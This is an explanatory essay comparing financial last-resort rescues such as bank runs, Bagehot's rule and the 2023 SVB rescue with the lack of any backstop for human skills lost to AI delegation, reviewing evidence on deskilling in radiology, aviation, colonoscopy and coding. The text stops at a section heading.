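# Irreversible loss of human capacity and the absence of a last-resort backstop

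## The argument that human capacity has no emergency backstop

Human capacity, as the term applies to AI, is the ability of people, professions and institutions to do a task, judge the results and take the task back from a machine. It can fade when an AI system does the work for long enough. One reason to worry about this more than about most losses is that people who have forgotten how to do something may have no rescuer, whereas a bank in trouble may have one.

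A government can stop a bank run over a weekend. Suppose depositors hear on Thursday that their bank has made heavy losses, and by Friday evening their withdrawals have left it nearly out of cash. If the government guarantees every deposit over the weekend, depositors have no reason to keep withdrawing on Monday. Now suppose an AI system has read the scans in a hospital's radiology department for ten years. The radiologists who learned to read scans unaided have retired, and their successors have only ever checked the system's output. If the system fails on a Friday, the hospital can't have people who can read scans alone in place by Monday, even with plenty of money and a government willing to help.

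The hospital is invented, and radiology has so far gone the other way. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Spanish specialists went back over that forecast for Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, and one head of radiology, José Luis del Cura, said that the number of radiologists had risen and the demand for them had risen further. (Radiologists have an obvious interest in this answer, though a headcount is at least easy to check.)

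In a less dramatic but real case, a department did lose its people. In July 2026 Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, laid off the twelve nurses who showed insurers that patients' care was medically necessary. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), the nurses had returned from a strike to find new software from Datavant, which they assumed was meant to clear the backlog, but they had to keep using it after the backlog was gone. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that their union calls the layoffs a breach of the protections against AI it had just won in its contract. Montefiore denies that the software replaced anyone and describes it as a nonclinical paperwork tool. Even on the union's account, the hospital gave up insurance review, not treatment, and nurses who can do that work are still around. Some hospitals do expect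 a clinical problem and are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*.

### Terms

A last-resort backstop is an actor or arrangement that can supply what has run out in an emergency when no one else can or will. The best-known example is the lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to solvent banks, against collateral, when other lenders have withdrawn. Such lending is an ex post rescue, an attempt to contain or reverse harm that has already begun. An ex ante limit restricts exposure before harm begins. A capital requirement does this for a bank, and a rule that radiologists must read some share of a hospital's scans unaided would do it for a radiology department.

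Bank regulators also separate rules that protect one firm from rules that protect the whole system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts capital buffers, stress tests and disclosure as microprudential, since they strengthen individual institutions. Macroprudential regulation deals with risks that firms share or pass on to each other, for instance through extra buffers that rise during a boom or stricter rules for the banks whose failure would hurt everyone. The difference carries over to human capacity quite directly. One hospital that has forgotten how to read scans can borrow readers from its neighbours. If all the hospitals in a country delegated the work in the same decade, there is nobody to borrow from. (Delegation means handing over a task so that people no longer regularly do it themselves.)

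Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes institutions and incentives, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Nobody in the imagined hospital acted recklessly, and each year's decision to rely on the system a little more may have been sensible.

Gradual disempowerment is the same kind of process at the scale of a civilisation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought to run. If the systems no longer need people, people's ability to steer them weakens too. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people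 did, and trouble in one system can aggravate trouble in the others. They expect that this could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, a loss they call effectively irreversible.

### Where capacity sits

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had because a tool now does the work. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the more reliable a system is, the more it erodes the abilities people need when it fails. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) distinguishes deskilling, as in experienced endoscopists (doctors who inspect the gut with a camera) whose unaided detection of growths declined after routine AI use, from the problem of trainees who never acquire the skill, as in novices whose learning suffered from unrestricted AI help.

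A profession or an organisation can lose capacity even if no member forgets anything, when skilled people retire and nobody has trained to replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the loss of junior jobs as a threat to the reproduction of expertise. It distinguishes the "capability debt" that builds up in people from an "institutional debt" in the wider structures that make resilience possible.

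An institution can also lose the power to take a task back, which depends on authority, money and procedure as well as skill. A benefits agency might still employ officers who could assess claims by hand, but have no budget for this work and a contract that forbids it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a corresponding ability in society as a whole, where people can use suitable institutions to shape the objectives of AI systems, challenge their decisions and revise the arrangements that govern them. This doesn't require anyone to supervise every action. A society can therefore give up many skills and still have the power to decide, but it can also lose the power to use skills that scattered individuals retain.

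How easily people notice a loss also depends on where it happens. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because a doctor who once passed an assessment now does worse on it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of organisations, where the gap stays invisible until a new kind of problem calls for judgment that no one there has had to develop. Both can be right, because an organisation full of people who started with AI has no earlier score to compare with, unlike the doctor.

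### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Finance can afford to run some risk because rescue exists. When the limits fail, central banks, governments and deposit insurers can supply money fast enough to contain much of the damage.
2. No emergency injection can restore lost human capacity. Skill comes from practice, practice takes time, and the people who could have taught it may be gone.
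3. Policy on structural AI risk should therefore lean further towards limits set in advance than financial policy does.

If past bank rescues saved the banks but left lasting damage elsewhere, then finance has less of a backstop than the argument implies, and the difference between finance and human capacity is smaller.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that no injection can restore capacity, which can be tested at each level. Researchers have measured how fast individuals' skills fade and how fast they return with practice. Professions and organisations have sometimes lost know-how that somebody later paid to rebuild. Mathematical models can show under what assumptions a stock of knowledge fails to recover. The obstacles to removing an AI system affect whether an institution could take the work back, even with willing staff. The claim can also be tested against possible emergency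 measures, such as recalling retired practitioners. If several of those work, the claim is too strong.

The conclusion depends on someone needing the capacity later, which neither premise establishes. Societies have lost many skills without regret, and the lack of radiologists may never matter if AI systems prove dependable or if one system can replace another that fails. A limit set in advance also has disadvantages every year, whether or not the emergency comes. The case for leaning towards limits therefore depends on how large those disadvantages are, how likely the need is, and the value of keeping the choice open.

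### Who has made the claim

The comparison with a lender of last resort comes from Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research in Berkeley. He proposes adapting Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to the AI systems that frontier laboratories run internally. Systems that could do more damage, or that behave less stably under pressure, would have to meet stricter controls, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. He also wants shutdown plans written in advance. Mehta lists several ways in which the banking analogy fails. No accounting identity lets an auditor check a laboratory's capabilities, no market continuously reprices its risk, and AI changes over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. Finally, central banks can inject liquidity when buffers fail, but for a misaligned AI system that spreads, he writes, "no equivalent ex-post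 instrument exists", and this "raises the stakes" on prevention.

That is a short remark in a discussion section, made without evidence, and it concerns AI systems that act against human intentions, not deskilling. People lose skills over years, whereas a spreading system might do its damage in hours, so there is far more time to notice the loss and retrain, provided that someone is measuring it. The argument may well extend from Mehta's case to human capacity, but that extension needs its own support.

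Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the longest version of the reasoning. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, and the paper is preliminary. They start from what makes bank capital work. If ρ(X) is the measured risk of a position X, then adding an amount m of cash lowers the risk by exactly that amount:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

The equation makes sense because money and losses are measured in the same unit, and because a later inflow can make up for an earlier loss. Neither condition holds for some harms that AI agents can cause, such as leaking a dataset, which no reserve can retrieve. For such harms, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection and reversal can satisfy a strict limit on harm, so only prevention is left.

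The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. It shows what follows if a harm is irreversible, but not which harms are. The paper's formula defines severity as the magnitude of the harm times (1 − ψ), where ψ combines the chance of detecting the harm with the ability to remedy it. ψ is close to zero for the leaked dataset, but somewhere between zero and one for a department that could retrain its staff in two years. In the department's case, the theorem's conclusion no longer necessarily follows.

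Their point about units transfers better, since no amount of money can produce more radiologists over a weekend. Insurance has a related problem. *Insuring the Fallback* finds that more liability cover for AI does not help buyers tell which firms have preserved their competence unless underwriters inspect how people actually work alongside the systems. A payout compensates the client but does not restore the firm's ability to do the work.

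*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations which withdraw an AI system tend to assume that the old abilities will return, but may instead face a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge (know-how passed on through practice and supervision) and less confidence in human judgment. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's two cases do little to show it. As Frimpong acknowledges, nobody has documented how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped its experimental hiring tool. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is well documented, but the record he draws on concerns debt, legitimacy and compensation, and does not show whether officials had lost any skill.

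Mendonca and Baily make a similar distinction in an opinion piece on interest.co.nz. They think regulators can manage the financial risk from AI if they act in time, but call its effect on workers a deeper challenge. However, they are writing about job losses, and people can lose their jobs without losing their skills.

### Degrees of irreversibility

For policy purposes, a loss is irreversible when people cannot restore the capacity at an acceptable cost within the time in which they need it. Suppose that retraining the imagined radiology department takes three years. The loss is expensive but reversible if a second AI system can cover the gap for five years, and irreversible if nothing can cover it and patients need their scans read within days. Spending more money, for example to hire readers from abroad, or accepting a lower standard can make a loss somewhat easier to reverse. The loss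 of the same skill can therefore be reversible in one hospital and irreversible in another.

Writers who call a loss of capacity irreversible often mean that recovery would be slow. Park, Kim and Han (2026) put "irreversible dependency" in the title of *The enrichment paradox*, and their model of skill and delegation includes a state in which people have delegated everything and know almost nothing. But the model also includes a small term for relearning from near zero, which makes recovery possible. With that term set at 0.01, recovery from that state takes on the order of a hundred times the model's ordinary learning time. The paper describes this as technically possible but far beyond the planning horizon of institutions. The recovery time depends heavily on the value of the term, which would presumably be larger, and recovery faster, in a country that could bring in teachers from elsewhere.

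When the loss of capacity is mild, the remedy can be simple. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as straightforward to treat in principle, by giving people back the practice that the tool displaced. If former staff are still in the labour market, an employer may only have to offer to rehire them. Thubron notes that more companies are rehiring workers they had replaced with AI, but does not name any.

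Sienicki and Sienicki set the strictest standard in their failure-mode analysis, which counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets that standard. They also separate how long a loss lasts from whether people can recover from it, since a collapse might last for generations and still be recoverable. By the same logic, a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what prevents recovery.

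That standard is too demanding for ordinary policy. A hospital that cannot read scans for three years has suffered a serious loss, even though every route to recovery is open. But asking for a mechanism is useful at any scale, because it replaces a vague fear with specific questions about who could still teach, who would come to learn, and whether anyone would let them do the work.

Some of those routes may close before an AI system has taken over anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to have it soon. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have had that effect if medical schools and hospitals had taken it. His forecast was wrong, but hospitals would now lack the specialists who began training after that year.

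## How financial rescues work and what they leave unrepaired

A bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to fail. In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) uses small round numbers to explain how this happens and why a government can often stop a run at almost no cost. His example is based on the model of bank runs that he and Philip Dybvig published in 1983.

### A bank run in numbers

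A hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank, and the bank invests all 100 in a long project. Each unit that stays in the project until the end becomes 2, but the bank gets back only 1 for each unit it withdraws halfway. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money halfway, but nobody knows in advance which ones. So the bank offers everyone a choice of 1.28 halfway or an equal share of whatever is left at the end. Someone investing alone would get 1 halfway or 2 at the end. Cautious people prefer the bank's offer because it pays them more if they need their money early.

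If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 25 × 1.28 = 32 and keeps 68 in the project. The 68 doubles to 136, and each of the other 75 depositors gets 136 / 75, or about 1.81. That is more than 1.28, so nobody who can wait has a reason to withdraw early.

Now suppose the patient depositors expect everyone to withdraw halfway. The bank can raise at most 100 at that point, enough to pay 78 people (paying 79 would take 101.12). Anyone who waits would get nothing, so everyone tries to withdraw, just as the patient depositors expected.

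In general, if a fraction f of the depositors withdraws halfway, each of those who wait gets

r₂(f) = 2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

and this drops below 1.28 once f passes 0.5625. With 56 withdrawals a patient depositor still does slightly better by waiting, and with 57 she does better by running. Beliefs therefore have to shift a long way before a run starts, and Diamond thinks this takes something that nearly all depositors see, such as a newspaper story. The story can even be false. A depositor who knows that it's false may still expect the others to act on it. Running is therefore sensible for each person even when it is disastrous for all of them, as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out. The article adds that the same thing happened outside ordinary banking in 2007, to financing vehicles that held mortgage securities and paid for them with short-term borrowing.

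Suppose the government promises depositors their 1.28 or their 1.81 whatever the others do. Patient depositors then have no reason to run, only 25 people withdraw, and the bank can pay everybody out of its own project, so the government pays nothing. Depositors believe the promise because a government can raise taxes to keep it, whereas a private insurer would need enormous reserves or might fail in the same run. A central bank can do much the same by lending to the bank, because it can create the money. The bank could also threaten to close the counter after the 25th withdrawal. That works in the simple version of the model, but in practice nobody knows how many people really need their money, and some of them would find the counter closed.

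The rescue costs so little because the project is still intact and the government only has to change what people expect.

Actual panics can be more complicated than the theory of bank runs, which an article from the Cato Institute criticizes for relying more on myths about American banking than on its history. The article cites Wigmore's argument that people in 1933 ran on banks they considered sound because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold instead. If he is right, a guarantee payable in dollars would have done little to calm them.

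### Bagehot's rule

The bank in Diamond's example is illiquid: its assets are worth enough to cover its debts, but it can't turn them into cash in time. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets will ever bring in. If the project goes wrong and each unit left until the end returns 1 instead of 2, the bank has 68 to divide among 75 people after 25 withdrawals, or about 0.91 each, and the patient depositors are now right to run. A central bank loan would cover the withdrawals, but the bank would have to repay it out of the same 68. Somebody has to bear the loss, whether shareholders, depositors or taxpayers.

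Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873) sets out the classic rule for central banks. In a panic, the central bank should lend at a very high rate of interest against all good banking securities, "as largely as the public ask for them". Requiring good securities helps to separate illiquid banks from insolvent ones, because an illiquid bank still has sound assets to pledge.

The high rate helped preserve the Bank of England's reserves by discouraging borrowing. People in a Victorian panic wanted gold or Bank of England notes, and the Bank had nearly exhausted its reserves several times by lending freely, according to the St. Louis Fed (2009). A modern central bank can create its own currency, so it has less need to ration it. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Federal Reserve lent much as Bagehot advised but at a very low rate, as Econlib notes.

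Telling illiquidity from insolvency is much harder in a panic than in theory, because the panic drives down the price of the securities that banks pledge as collateral. Laeven and Valencia (2026) suggest in *Systemic Banking Crises Database* that this is one reason some governments have kept lending to banks that needed new capital or closure. Another reason is that a government may not have the money to recapitalise them.

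### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, and about 90% of its deposits were uninsured. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The bank failed on Friday, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took it over, according to My Central Oregon's news report *Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. In the two days after Thursday's run, depositors at Signature Bank in New York withdrew more than $10 billion, about a fifth of that bank's deposits.

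In a joint statement on Sunday 12 March 2023, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC promised Silicon Valley Bank's depositors access to all their money from Monday morning, at no loss to the taxpayer (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement on Actions*, 2023). They gave Signature's depositors the same protection. The FDIC can normally protect only insured deposits. The agencies used an exception that requires two-thirds of both the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards to vote for it and the Treasury secretary to determine that there is an emergency (WilmerHale, *Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors*, 2023). The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans on favourable terms.

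The rescue succeeded in stopping the panic. Laeven and Valencia estimate that emergency lending peaked at about 1% of American banks' liabilities and that restructuring had no fiscal cost. They credit the early intervention with keeping the runs from becoming systemic.

But neither bank survived. A third, First Republic, received $30 billion in deposits from eleven other banks on 16 March, which regulators welcomed as a show of support (FDIC, 2023). It still failed on 1 May, and JPMorgan Chase bought almost all of it. In a separate crisis in Switzerland the same month, the central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, around a fifth of the country's annual output, and UBS still had to take the bank over. These rescues protected depositors and allowed time for a sale, but they did not save the organisations.

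### Four conditions for a rescue

Rescues like these depend on four conditions, which apply just as well to losses that have nothing to do with banks.

1. **Match.** The rescuer supplies the same thing that has run out.
2. **Supply.** The rescuer can produce more of it on demand.
3. **Timing.** It arrives before the shortage has done damage that it can't undo.
4. **Rescuer.** Somebody with the competence and authority to act is still standing.

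A town with a polluted reservoir may meet all the conditions if a neighbouring water company can send enough tankers within a day. If its only archive burns down, the town doesn't meet them, because nobody can replace the documents. Banks meet the conditions unusually well, but not always.

A loan gives an insolvent bank more cash for a while, but the bank's debts still exceed its assets. New capital would supply what is missing. Because that capital is also money, finance can match a rescue to the loss more easily than most fields can.

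In the early 1930s, many countries could not supply enough money for rescues because the gold standard tied the money a central bank could issue to its reserves, which were shrinking. In his Nobel lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations*, Bernanke (2022) recalls that countries that had left gold by 1931, or had never been on it, recovered sooner than those that stayed. The power to create money on demand is therefore partly a political choice, and it still has limits. Lebanon froze bank deposits in 2019, and no Lebanese government could plausibly raise enough to cover the financial system's losses. Laeven and Valencia cite an estimate of about $70 billion, more than three times the country's yearly output.

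The rescue of American banks in the same decade came late. Roosevelt closed every bank in March 1933, promising that only healthy ones would reopen, and Congress approved deposit insurance soon afterwards. The two measures ended panics that had begun in late 1930, but by the end of 1933 only a little over half as many banks were operating as in 1929.

That delay arose from a failed handover of responsibility for stopping panics. Before 1913, associations of city banks called clearinghouses usually contained panics by agreeing to stop paying out cash for a time. Nobody had abolished this backstop, but Bernanke (1983), drawing on Friedman and Schwartz's monetary history, reports in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* that the clearinghouses apparently felt relieved of the duty once the Federal Reserve existed. The Federal Reserve then proved unable or unwilling to take it on.

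### The damage that remains

Finance has been much less successful at undoing the effects of panics than at stopping them. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) studied a large set of rich and poor countries and found no significant rebound in output after financial crises, though output did partly rebound after civil wars. In a later summary, *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), they put the persistent loss at 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both occur together.

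Persistent here means that output stays below its old path even after growth returns to its old rate. If an economy with an output of 100 would have grown by 2% a year but loses 10% in a crisis, then after ten years of normal growth it produces about 110 instead of about 122. The gap never closes, even though each year's growth looks healthy. It is also easy to overlook, because economists tend to lower their estimates of what an economy could have produced towards what it did produce.

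These figures undermine the idea that an economy recovers fully once the rescue money arrives. They do not prove that rescues fail, because they don't compare the same crisis with and without a rescue, and the losses might have been far larger without one. Cerra and Saxena (2017) also found that recessions of all types leave permanent losses on average, so such losses are not unique to banking crises.

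Laeven and Valencia's database covers 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and records the cost of rescues separately from the loss of output.

| Median across crises | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gross fiscal cost, % of GDP | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Output lost over four years, % of one year's trend GDP | 31.75 | 10.8 |

In rich countries the median output loss is nearly five times the median fiscal cost, or almost 8% of output in each of the four years. These countries have the strongest institutions and the widest choice of rescue tools. Laeven and Valencia suggest that rich countries' larger financial systems do more harm when they break down. They also mention that monetary and fiscal support may make it less urgent to restructure weak banks, and so prolong a crisis.

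There are two reasons to discount the table somewhat. It measures output losses against the pre-crisis trend, and Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks may account for part of those losses. The selection of cases matters at least as much. The database counts an episode as a crisis only if the losses were severe or the government had to intervene on a large scale, so it leaves out quick successes such as March 2023 and makes rescue look worse than it is.

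### Knowledge that money did not replace

Neither set of figures shows what was lost. Bernanke's 1983 paper offers one answer, which comes closer than any other finding about finance to describing a loss of human capacity.

Friedman and Schwartz had explained the Depression mainly by the collapse of the money supply. Bernanke thought this could not account for how long it lasted, and he looked at what banks do besides holding deposits. A bank learns to tell borrowers who will repay from those who won't, using its staff's expertise, the information they have gathered and their long relationships with customers. When a bank closed, its good borrowers had to approach lenders who did not know them. Big companies could manage without a local bank, but households, farmers and small firms often couldn't. Bernanke argued that the bank failures had raised the cost of credit intermediation, which is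 the cost of getting savings to good borrowers, including the cost of screening borrowers and the losses from bad ones.

To test this, he tried to reproduce the monthly path of industrial output from mid-1930 to March 1933. Using only unexpected changes in money or prices, he could account for no more than half of the fall. When he added the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing firms, the average squared error dropped by about half. He acknowledged that if depositors ran because they saw a slump coming, bank failures would precede falls in output without causing them.

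After 1933, the panics were over, the government was pumping large sums into banks, and the banks held so much cash that money seemed plentiful. Yet life insurance companies made only $16 million of mortgage loans in 1934, down from $525 million in 1929. A new federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, made 71% of all mortgage loans in 1934. By Bernanke's moderate estimate, the financial system was impaired for about five years, from the beginning of 1931 to the end of 1935.

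It is hard to say how much of the handicap came from lost knowledge, because lenders had also become timid and many borrowers were bankrupt. Lenders in Canada, which had no serious danger of bank runs, also pulled back, though less sharply. In a letter to Bernanke, printed in INET's *Bernanke v. Kindleberger*, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger objected that the analysis left out the fall in prices caused by the dollar's appreciation in 1931.

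Later research supports the part about knowledge more directly. In his Nobel lecture, Bernanke explains that because the law did not allow banks to open branches, a few local banks generally served each smaller community, and their failure "destroyed local information capital". He cites work by Cohen, Hachem and Richardson, who found that bank closures hurt business more in areas where banks and borrowers had closer ties. A loss of knowledge about borrowers would produce that pattern, but a shortage of money alone would not obviously do so.

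Finance, too, has losses that no injection of money repairs, and it differs from human capacity only in degree. But the loss was not permanent, because lenders got to know borrowers again within several years, and a public agency did part of the work in the meantime.

Most of this knowledge was lost because nobody rescued the banks in time. If the Federal Reserve had kept the solvent banks open in 1930, their loan officers would have stayed in their jobs. Earlier spending could have kept together the people who had this knowledge, which money could not recreate after a bank closed.

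### Moral hazard

People who expect a rescue have less reason to avoid needing one, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has no money of its own. It can make safe loans that return 104, leaving its owners 4, or risky loans that return 130 or 60 with equal chances. The risky loans return less on average, at 95, but the owners keep 30 if the loans succeed and lose nothing if they fail, so the owners expect to gain 15. If the loans fail, the deposit insurer covers the shortfall of 40. Insurance also removes depositors' reason to check how risky the loans are and to demand a higher rate or move their money in response.

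A rescue can also do harm by keeping a bad bank in business. Bagehot, quoted in Baird (2009), called aid to a bad bank the surest way to prevent a good one from taking its place. The rescue of March 2023 may add to this problem, since companies with large uninsured deposits now have some reason to expect the government to protect them.

But not every rescue creates moral hazard. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found in *Bagehot for beginners* that the Bank of England's exposure to defaults fell as its emergency lending expanded in the mid-nineteenth century. The Bank lent freely, but against good collateral. Diamond likewise expects deposit insurance to cause trouble if regulation is poorly designed.

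Capital requirements deal with the problem directly. If the owners in the example must put up 30 of the 100 themselves and owe depositors only 70, safe loans leave them 34. The gamble leaves them either 60 or nothing, an average of 30, so they choose the safe loans.

Finance therefore sets limits in advance even where rescue is available, partly because the prospect of rescue encourages risk-taking. This complicates the argument that human capacity needs stricter limits because it has no backstop. If nobody can restore a lost skill, an organisation that would bear the loss has good reason to be careful without any rule. But an organisation can mistakenly believe that rescue is available, and that belief is enough to create moral hazard. A hospital that assumes it could always hire back people who read scans has much the same reason to neglect training as an insured bank has to gamble.

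## How individual skills fade and how fast they return

A hospital that assumes it could always rehire the people who read its scans is relying on what they would still know. How much they would still know and how soon they could work again depend partly on why they lost the ability.

People forget skills they don't practise, so an accountant who hasn't calculated depreciation by hand for ten years may have to look up the steps. Performance can also decline because people pay less attention. A doctor who inspects the gut while a program analyses the same images may search less carefully, and may keep doing so when the program is off, even though she has forgotten nothing. Other people never learn the skill, because a tool did the task whenever they would have practised it. Medical educators now call this never-skilling, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026).

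All of these people would do badly if tested without the tool, but they need different remedies. The accountant needs a refresher. The doctor may only need to work for a few days knowing that nothing will catch what she misses. A trainee who never learned the skill needs the full training.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a task and then stopped practising it. Skill loss grew with time and reached about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than roughly 92% of people straight after training. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and tasks that depend on speed lasted better than those that depend on accuracy. These losses are measured from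 the end of training, so they are a poor guide to how fast someone who has done a job for twenty years would lose skill.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar split among professionals in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. That is only a correlation among sixteen people, but it suggests that supervising a machine attentively may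 preserve some of the skill.

The work people hand to AI systems, such as reading images or checking contracts, is mostly cognitive and depends on accuracy. If the older findings carry over, skills of this kind fade faster.

A well-known 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade, much longer than any AI experiment has lasted. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports. The study had no test scores from before the automation, so it can't show how much skill the accountants lost or how quickly they could have relearned it.

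### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens experienced professionals comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen in real time, but doctors had it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked back at colonoscopies done without the program and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

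*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69).

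Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because the doctors stayed in practice. After the program arrived, they still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without it over three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that constant exposure to AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues gives this some support. It found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a program, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026).

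The program may also not have caused the fall in detection. The researchers did not choose at random which doctors were exposed to it, and they had no comparison group of centres that never received it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may vary with the season or may already have been falling. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

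The researchers reply that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, according to The Hospitalist. One careless doctor or odd clinic is therefore unlikely to explain it, but a change that affected all the centres at once still could. The researchers were also surprised that the fall was steeper in centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has a lucky three months will usually do worse in the next three.

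### Learning that did not take place

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They recruited 52 software engineers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could also ask an AI assistant capable of writing the complete answer. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

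The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check AI-written code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

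Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how engineers used the assistant. Those who let it write or repair their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But each group had only two to seven members, and they chose their own way of working, so the engineers who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

These engineers hadn't known Trio before the trial, so they didn't lose a skill. They learned less of Trio in one sitting and took the quiz straight afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial can't show whether such a gap lasts.

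*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments on skills that most adults already have. Participants worked through a series of problems, alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

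| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI assistant could solve those problems for people who couldn't do fractions. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped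 problems was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore depends heavily on the reading experiment, which was the smallest.

The smaller gap in the second experiment is still a real finding, but people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill doesn't explain it. The control group had just solved eleven problems unaided and was presumably warmed up. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards. They may also have found unaided work more tiresome after seeing a machine do it in seconds. Liu and colleagues propose this as one explanation, and warn that such effects could build up over years and become hard to reverse. Their experiments can't test that, or show whether the effect lasts even a few hours, because they tested people only immediately after removing the assistant.

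### Results that point the other way

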